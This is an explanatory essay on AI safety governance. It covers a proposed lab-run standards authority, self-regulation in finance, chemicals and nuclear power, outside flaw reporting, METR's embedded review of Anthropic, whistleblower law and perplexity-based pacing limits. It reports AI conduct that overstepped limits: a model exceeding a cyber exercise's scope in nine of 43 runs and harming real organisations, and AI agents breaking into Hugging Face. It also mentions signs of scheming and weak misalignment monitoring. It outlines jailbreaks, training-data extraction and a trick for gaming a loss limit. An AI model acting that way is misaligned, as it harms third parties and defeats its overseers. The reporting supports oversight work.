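The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. On 14 July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he asked the United States to create a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. Labs would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the American market. The body would eventually write secret tests, so that labs could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs. Hassabis wanted independent members to hold most of the board's seats, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

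Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a federal agency like the FAA, with the power from its first day to block a model's release.

Within a week, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a version of Hassabis's plan. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA, would also have supervised the new body. The federal plan then stalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). According to Li Jia's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also objected, and the White House told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves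 first.

### What the companies have confirmed

The labs have said little in public. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Almost everything else, including the authority's name and launch date, comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. No launch, charter or list of members is known as of 5 December.

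In Li's summary, the authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and approve auditors. It would also spell out what the labs' earlier voluntary promises require in practice, which could be its most useful task. For example, OpenAI has promised "sufficient" safeguards, and a shared definition of "sufficient" would let an auditor judge whether a safeguard qualifies.

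The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to CAISI, the federal centre that already does so under voluntary agreements. Membership was also undecided. The group did not expect the first assessments to cover Meta or most developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, though these developers might come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. If the authority leaves them out, a rival can release an equally dangerous model untested, but including them means they have to follow rules that their competitors wrote.

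Stan found no account of how the authority would enforce anything.

All three labs already belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum funds safety research, publishes advice on testing, and lets members warn one another confidentially about threats. It does not approve auditors or rule on whether a member's model is safe to release. The new authority would approve auditors and might do something close to ruling on releases. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations mainly to answer public worry.

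### Why brokers obey FINRA

In 1938 Congress allowed stockbrokers to form associations that would regulate their members under the SEC's supervision. Joining was optional, but the law let members refuse outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so a firm that stayed out lost money. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly every firm that trades securities with the public. FINRA, formed in 2007 by merging two older regulators, now has more than 3,000 member firms.

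Suppose a broker persuades a retired teacher to put her savings into a risky fund that pays the broker a high commission. FINRA can fine the broker's firm $200,000. The firm pays because FINRA could otherwise expel it, and it would have to close since it could no longer lawfully sell shares to the public anywhere in the country.

The SEC, in turn, must approve most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties, and can remove its officers. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held, in a preliminary ruling, that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. A private body in the United States can hardly exercise that much power over a company unless a public body supervises it.

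Even so, critics call FINRA too lenient. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, identified at least 13 candidates from public records.

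### A FINRA without the law

If membership is voluntary, a lab can resign. Suppose a lab expects a new model to earn $40 million a week. The authority's testers find that the model helps novices make biological weapons, and they ask for six more weeks of work on safeguards, a delay that would cost the lab $240 million. A regulator with FINRA's powers could keep the model off the market until the lab finished the work. The planned authority could expel the lab, which would then release the model on schedule. A lab that considered only money would accept the delay only if membership was worth more than $240 million.

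Membership might become that valuable if big customers or insurers refused to deal with labs outside the authority. Hassabis expects the label "frontier lab" to carry prestige, though a company with a famous model probably has enough prestige already. The founders could also sign a contract, enforceable in court, with financial penalties for breaking the rules. But the labs would write the contract and pay the people who decide whether they had broken it.

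### Chemical plants, factories and reactors

The chemical industry tried self-regulation after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The industry's American trade association required its members to join a programme called Responsible Care, which had codes on pollution, accidents and transport. For the programme's first decade or so, members reported their own progress, and the association did not punish those that fell behind.

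King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies, using public records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 American plants between 1987 and 1996. They judged each plant against others of similar size in the same line of business. Members' plants did not improve faster than the rest, and the data suggested they improved more slowly. Companies with worse emissions were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox concluded that unless it has penalties, a programme like this attracts firms that want the reputation without doing the work.

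Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later extended the data to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a separate study they found that membership reduced accidents by more than two thirds. A plausible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from steady pollution. If so, labs would cooperate best on problems that hurt the lab itself, such as the theft of a model, and worst on harms that fall on other people.

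In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied when a company's promise to police itself leads to better behaviour. They followed American industrial sites covered by the federal air pollution law from 1993 to 2003. Some sites had joined a programme that lowered penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. These sites were more likely to keep their promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors often, and less likely if they had joined under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record to begin with. The study was not an experiment, so the sites that joined may have differed in ways the data missed. Still, the link with frequent inspections gives little support to the hope that self-regulation can replace a regulator.

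The usual example of success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every American company that runs a commercial reactor belongs. Teams that include engineers from other utilities inspect and grade each plant about every two years, and the chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting. The industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account, so a bad one can cost a company money. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and roughly one a year by the mid-1990s.

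INPO can't take all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant, was tightening its own rules over the same years. Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how much INPO relied on the Commission. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. Only then did INPO's president tell the utility's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the utility's top executives soon left.

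The utilities also had an unusual reason to care about one another's safety, since another meltdown anywhere might have closed all their plants. They sold electricity mostly in separate territories, so they could share their methods without helping a competitor. To some extent, frontier labs also worry that an accident at one could shut down the others, but they compete for the same customers.

### Who is for it and who is against

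Hassabis mainly argues that a technical body can keep up with AI by revising its tests, perhaps every quarter. Public agencies can be far slower, as the US workplace safety agency was. The labs also have the engineers, computers and models, which an outside body would have to ask for. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the July proposal, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who has generally opposed regulation, thought it better than direct government control. Both were responding to the version with federal oversight, so their views may not apply to the private version.

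Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the European code, understood the case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted a clear timetable for making them compulsory, with independent audits. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace…*, similarly argues from banking's experience that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with those labs, which gives Gomez an interest in the dispute but also means his company would notice a barrier early. A test that costs $5 million per model is a small expense for Google but could keep a start-up out of the market.

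The evidence from other industries favours Bengio and Steele. A private authority could still be useful without binding anyone, because a regulator could later adopt its tests, as lawmakers did with WCAG. DNA suppliers also showed that a consortium of competitors can agree on a fairly strict rule. But that rule cost the suppliers a few dollars per order, while a frontier lab might have to give up months of sales.

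### What competitors may lawfully agree on

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts usually weigh the benefits and harms of a joint technical standard, and most standards survive. Courts are much harsher on agreements to limit what competitors sell. A shared test for whether a model helps to make pathogens looks like an ordinary standard, while an agreement by every lab to hold back new models for six months looks more like a limit on what they sell.

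A safety motive offers limited protection against antitrust claims. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, though the association argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Ten years later the Court ruled against a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring. Steel companies had packed a meeting of a fire-safety standards body with some 230 recruits to keep plastic pipes out of its code, and won the vote 394 to 390.

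On 18 September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). They accept that each lab may slow down on its own, but argue that the companies agreed to do so together when the other three leaders publicly supported an essay by Amodei on 12 September. Public statements of support are weak evidence of a deal, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to be cautious about any joint rule on the timing of releases.

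AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the unnamed antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. The Justice Department can give such guidance in a business review letter, which tells companies whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan they have described.

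The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. For instance, a 2004 statute limits the damages a standards organisation can owe if it notifies the government of its work. To qualify, the organisation must be open to affected parties and balance their interests, so the authority would probably have to give companies like Cohere a real say. The labs on its committees would still be liable for full damages, because the statute protects only the organisation.

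## Can outsiders test frontier models and report flaws as they do with software?

The labs' planned authority would approve auditors, but outsiders have tested AI models for years without anyone's approval. In 2023 researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities found that a simple instruction could make ChatGPT reproduce parts of its training data, including strangers' phone numbers and email addresses. They spent about $200 on queries. They told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later, much as Project Zero might handle a browser flaw. Each of these steps is harder with an AI model than with ordinary software.

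### Finding, reporting, fixing and publishing

A bug in ordinary software usually reappears when someone repeats the same steps. A language model's output is partly random, so the same question may produce a dangerous answer once and harmless ones the next 50 times. If a chatbot gives harmful medical advice in 1% of its replies to a certain question, a researcher who asks it 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of seeing the failure at least once. A developer who then asks it 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing no failure, and may dismiss the report. The developer would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. A useful report therefore has to include the failure rate and the number of attempts.

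It is also less clear who should receive the report. In July 2023 Zou and colleagues showed that attacks developed on freely downloadable models also worked against ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Someone who finds such a flaw has to contact every affected developer, and perhaps the companies that have built products on their models. CERT/CC can pass on a report about ordinary software, but no equally established centre handles flaws in an AI model's behaviour.

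Developers often can't repair a model completely. They can block a particular instruction with a filter or train the model to refuse it, but the weakness behind it may remain. The researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data noted that stopping their method did not remove the memorised text from the model. Stricter filters also block more harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose. If the model's weights are public, the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

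Publishing a flaw is therefore riskier for AI models than for software. Once most customers have installed a software patch, the details of the flaw are much less useful to attackers, but a method for getting dangerous biological advice from a model may keep working, perhaps on several companies' models. A careful finder might publish only the type of flaw, its severity and the developer's response, but then other researchers cannot check the claim. A lab may also guess that the finder will never publish the details, which would weaken the threat that gave software vendors much of their reason to meet a deadline.

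### A form, a safe harbour and a shared centre

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI. Its 34 contributors include specialists in machine learning, law and software security. One of them founded Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties and could gain business from the proposal.

They drafted a standard form for reporting flaws. The reporter identifies the system and its version, describes the problem, explains how to reproduce it, and estimates how severe and how common it is. The reporter then states which of the developer's policies the behaviour breaks and who could be harmed. For the faulty medical advice, the reporter would attach the question, the replies and the failure rate, and name patients as the people at risk. If someone has already been hurt, the reporter adds when and how. Two developers who received reports in this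 format could at least tell whether they had the same flaw.

Longpre and colleagues also wanted developers to accept reports on a broad range of flaws and offer a safe harbour to researchers who follow agreed rules, such as protecting other people's data. An earlier proposal, which Longpre led in 2024, called for both a legal and a technical safe harbour. The technical one would protect researchers from losing their accounts, which matters because a test of a model's safeguards can look just like an attempt to misuse the model.

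That resemblance is also the best argument against a broad promise. If a person asks a model for help with a pathogen, the lab cannot safely assume good faith just because the person later says it was research. The 2024 proposal suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, and giving people whose accounts are closed a way to appeal. Vouching would reduce the danger but could exclude independent researchers, who found many of the early flaws in ordinary software.

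The third part of the 2025 proposal was a shared coordination centre that would send each report to every affected developer and help decide when to publish. Someone would have to fund the centre and sort the good reports from the bad, which has been a burden for PHP's volunteers. Its files would also be a valuable target for thieves.

### What the labs accept

No frontier lab is known to have adopted all of this. The Frontier Model Forum lets its members share warnings, which is part of a coordination centre's job, but an outside researcher cannot use it to reach every developer.

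The labs have mostly extended their bug bounties to cover flaws in models, but on different terms from those for software. OpenAI's first bounty, in April 2023, covered security flaws but not jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. In 2025 it offered $25,000 to the first person to find a general way past its safeguards against biological misuse. Applicants had to be approved and sign a confidentiality agreement. In March 2026 it opened a programme for safety flaws, such as attacks that make an AI agent act against its user's interests, but still excluded ordinary jailbreaks.

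Anthropic began paying invited testers for general jailbreaks in August 2024, with rewards of up to $15,000, and raised the maximum to $25,000 the next year. Google started a separate AI bounty in October 2025, with rewards of up to $30,000. Google pays for attacks that make an AI product do something harmful, such as leak a user's data, but asks people to report jailbreaks and harmful text through the product's feedback button.

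OpenAI and Anthropic also offer security researchers a legal safe harbour, but it mainly covers conventional security flaws and is narrower than the protection Longpre and colleagues wanted for research on a model's behaviour. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, published a safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. The confidentiality terms may matter more than the money, because a tester who has agreed not to publish cannot set a deadline for disclosure.

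### Testing what is not for sale

A security researcher can buy a phone, take it apart and keep testing it whether or not the manufacturer approves. An outsider can also buy access to a released AI model, but the model runs on the lab's computers, so the lab can close the account or change the model during a test. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only with the lab's consent.

Some failures never appear in the public product, so outsiders cannot find them by testing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. For eleven months, filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors.

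With a developer's consent, outsiders can test a frontier model quite extensively. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, a version of Claude Mythos 5 without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI reported in August that the model had gone beyond the exercise's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI published this result even though it was embarrassing for both Anthropic and itself. It had deliberately left the internet connection on, and has since changed that practice.

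More limited access produces weaker conclusions. Before Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tested it through the API on 38 of its own hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, so METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities without harder tasks. Based partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

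### METR's review of October 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on several claims, including that the company's models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's precautions would probably prevent much of the possible harm.

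Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based the review only on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

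The public version left out examples that had made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Outsiders who read only that version would probably have been too reassured. The reviewers had no independent way to check the internal version. They could criticise its reasoning, but they could not search Anthropic's records for incidents it had missed or described badly.

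Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. The review was critical, which suggests that Anthropic did not use its veto to protect its reputation. But even an unused veto can make reviewers more cautious, particularly if they hope to be invited back.

Even a limited review can catch mistakes. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's earlier claim that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic had cited a survey about how people used the model and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected the claim on Anthropic's evidence alone.

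### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff have company equipment, desks and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings. It can still require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides which information falls into those categories.

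Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies the arrangement by explaining that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders can instead examine the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central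 estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

The public still cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, mainly to keep it from other AI developers. METR could freely share its broad conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

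*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains why that is a serious loss. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks labs' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that evaluators should therefore produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Rival labs could then copy what works, outside scientists could form their own views, and everyone could see which evaluators were too friendly. The November assessment fell well short of that standard, though Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

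Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat "No". METR shares a research centre with some lab employees, and some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges argues that auditor independence rules would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last objection is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners working inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners.

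METR's involvement has still been useful. Anthropic had found the three attacks it disclosed in July by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling files for METR in August found transcripts they had previously missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

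Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR some access. They joined Anthropic in a trial assessment in early 2026, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

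ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the researchers warned that communications about the dismissals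 had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak".

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right without seeing the policies and the messages. A lab may have good reason to punish a leak, even to an evaluator it has hired, because an evaluator needs some secrets and not others. But whichever account is right, the dispute is a problem for outside review. Evaluators depend on employees to explain unfamiliar records and mention the ones nobody thought to request. Employees who are unsure what they may say are safest answering only the exact question. Written rules on what they may share, agreed before the evaluators arrive, would protect both the employees and the company's secrets.

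### Who the law protects

California's SB 53 protects frontier lab employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Labs may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the person who made the report each month what they are doing about it.

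That list does not include METR or journalists. An employee who tells an evaluator about a danger may therefore have no protection under SB 53, even if the lab invited the evaluator to work in the same office. The provision also does not cover the six METR staff at Anthropic, because they are not Anthropic employees. An older California law protects workers in any job who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a supervisor, but many dangerous decisions about AI are lawful.

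European law is broader. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors as well as employees, and lets them go public if the authorities fail to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger. The AI Office has accepted confidential reports about AI developers since November 2025. These measures may be of little help to someone employed in San Francisco.

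In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI workers who report security flaws or dangers to public safety, but Congress is not known to have passed it. Some employees may gain protection through securities law instead. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, which could include a false statement to investors about safety but not an honest disclosure of a serious danger.

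## What would give an outside AI safety standard force?

An evaluator who finds something alarming inside a lab can call it a breach only if a rule forbids it. Such rules are hard to write because there is no agreed measure of how safe a frontier model is. The W3C could require a contrast ratio of 4.5 to 1 between text and background because researchers had measured how much sensitivity to contrast people lose as their sight declines. No comparable research shows how much help a model can give with a pathogen before the help becomes too dangerous.

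### Steps or results

A process standard avoids the problem by regulating what the lab does. It might require that, before a lab releases a model, two outside teams spend four weeks trying to get the model to help with a biological weapon. An auditor can check the contracts and the dates. But a lab could hire weak teams, meet every requirement and still release a dangerous model.

An outcome standard might require that novices with the model do no better on a laboratory task than novices with a search engine. That leaves the developer free to choose its safeguards, but the result is easy to get wrong. If 10% of novices succeed with a search engine and 20% with the model, a trial with 50 people in each group would miss the difference about 70% of the time, using the usual statistical test. Testers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

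Current proposals lean towards regulating process rather than results. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out principles for legislation (Amodei, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) lists five in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Three cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the labs. The other two, a speed limit on AI that improves itself and a broader slowdown of frontier development, would require measuring results.

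*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) suggests that standards bodies list the simpler abilities a model needs before it can do something dangerous, and that labs adopt the list in their frameworks. Two testers are more likely to agree on whether a model has one of these abilities than on whether it offers "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon, the wording of an early OpenAI threshold. Somebody would still have to decide which abilities are needed first, and a model might become dangerous without having the ones listed.

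In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (June 2025), the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi argue that traditional standards bodies should standardise settled, "trailing-edge" matters, such as how a company manages risk, and leave the newest questions to faster organisations. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and used fairness in language models as their case. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write, and the committee has to reach consensus, which is difficult when researchers disagree about the facts. Under their proposal, government AI safety institutes, industry consortia and other faster organisations would write the detailed tests. Roberts and Ziosi call these organisations "regulatory intermediaries" because they stand between the regulator and the companies and explain what a general rule requires.

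The division makes sense for speed, but it gives the hardest decisions to groups that may depend on the labs. One consortium Roberts and Ziosi mention, the Frontier Model Forum, is made up of the companies the tests would cover. Fairness is also a different problem from catastrophic risk, and they caution that their case may not represent other areas.

A committee could instead write a standard that allows approval only of systems whose safety somebody knows how to verify. If experts cannot agree on any evidence that would show a type of system to be safe enough, the developer cannot get approval until such evidence exists. Drug licensing works this way, since a company that cannot design a convincing trial does not get a licence. This answers the complaint that nobody knows how to measure safety, because it makes the developer responsible for solving that problem. But it works only where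 the law requires approval before sale and offers no easier alternative. A lab can ignore a voluntary standard, and a committee with many company members may never reach consensus on a text that keeps their products off the market.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed basing limits on perplexity, a number that labs already calculate but that measures only the first of the two main stages of training a language model. In that first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a huge collection of text. In the second, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as programming, and the developers reward good results.

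To calculate perplexity, a tester runs the model on text it has not seen and notes the probability *p* the model gave to each actual next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one in four, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. At one in two, the loss is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

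In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that labs should use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Developers would promise not to pass a common limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. OpenAI also published its own scores, which were roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for the latest models. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so these figures must be losses. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

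Rules tied to pretraining once looked practical because, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, regulators could track pretraining through the computing power and energy it used and roughly predict the resulting model's abilities. The thresholds in European and Californian law rest on the same idea. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has an advantage over these thresholds because it also reflects improvements in how efficiently a lab uses its computers.

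Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes these drawbacks and includes his figures.

Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also expects a cap on pretraining to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that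 faulty training exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan's other objection is that a lab could easily worsen its score without weakening the model. Suppose the rule forbids a loss below 0.80, and a lab has a model at 0.75. The lab alters the model so that it always gives a 5% probability to a meaningless symbol and shrinks every other probability to 95% of its former value. This adds −ln 0.95, or 0.051, to the loss, which rises to 0.801, so the model now complies. Anyone who uses it can delete the symbol and get the original back.

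An auditor would catch that trick. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe an even cruder one in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, in which a model never produces the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity. They worry more about cases where honest people could disagree. A lab might have good technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to divide words into tokens differently, but these changes would also affect the score. They want a third party to settle disputes and auditors who can read the training code. Pachocki's essay provides neither. With a third party, they would still support the limit, since labs could amend a flawed standard later. Their larger worry is that labs would keep discovering better training methods under the limit and then advance suddenly when it ended.

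Other measures have similar problems. Dean and Larsen propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that labs disclose how they divide their computing power, so outsiders could see whether the share spent on making models more capable had fallen. They concede that their basic method would not withstand labs determined to cheat, but estimate that stricter auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. Kaplan wants to track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. For now, perplexity looks more useful as a trigger for closer examination than as a standalone limit. A lab would gain less by disguising its score if other evidence could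 prompt the same examination.

### Writing a standard into law

A legislature or regulator can require companies to follow an existing standard, as several did with WCAG. The EU plans to do this for high-risk AI systems, using European standards that have been delayed. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. California's SB 53 works less directly, by giving force to any outside standard that a lab adopts in its own framework.

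The White House may also build on the accord on audits and internal controls that six companies signed in September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Officials are considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If they do, auditors will need a standard to audit against, and an outside body could supply one if it had it finished. This would fail if the standard was late or the labs persuaded legislators to choose a weaker one.

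Legislators who adopt an outside standard must choose between a fixed version and whatever version is current. A fixed text goes out of date, as happened with the American rule that adopted WCAG 2.1. AI standards would age faster. Pistillo points out that OpenAI wrote its first framework when GPT-4 was the newest model. Within about a year, OpenAI's models had shown signs of scheming, or pursuing hidden aims, which the framework did not cover.

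If a law automatically adopts later versions of a standard, a private committee can change what companies must do without a vote by elected officials. The US Supreme Court objected to something similar in 1936, when it struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Federal agencies that incorporate a standard must therefore name the edition and make a new rule to update it. The Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's guidance, which is less troubling because NIST is a public agency and the reference only creates a defence. An AI law could copy the compromise in Cambridge's 1977 ordinance, which automatically adopted later biosafety amendments unless they relaxed the precautions.

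People may also have to pay to read a rule they must obey, because many standards bodies depend on income from selling their standards. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four safety standards, mostly for toys, and the Commission refused. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for the nonprofits, holding that standards of this kind form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them. The Court did not abolish the copyright in standards or order anyone to post them online.

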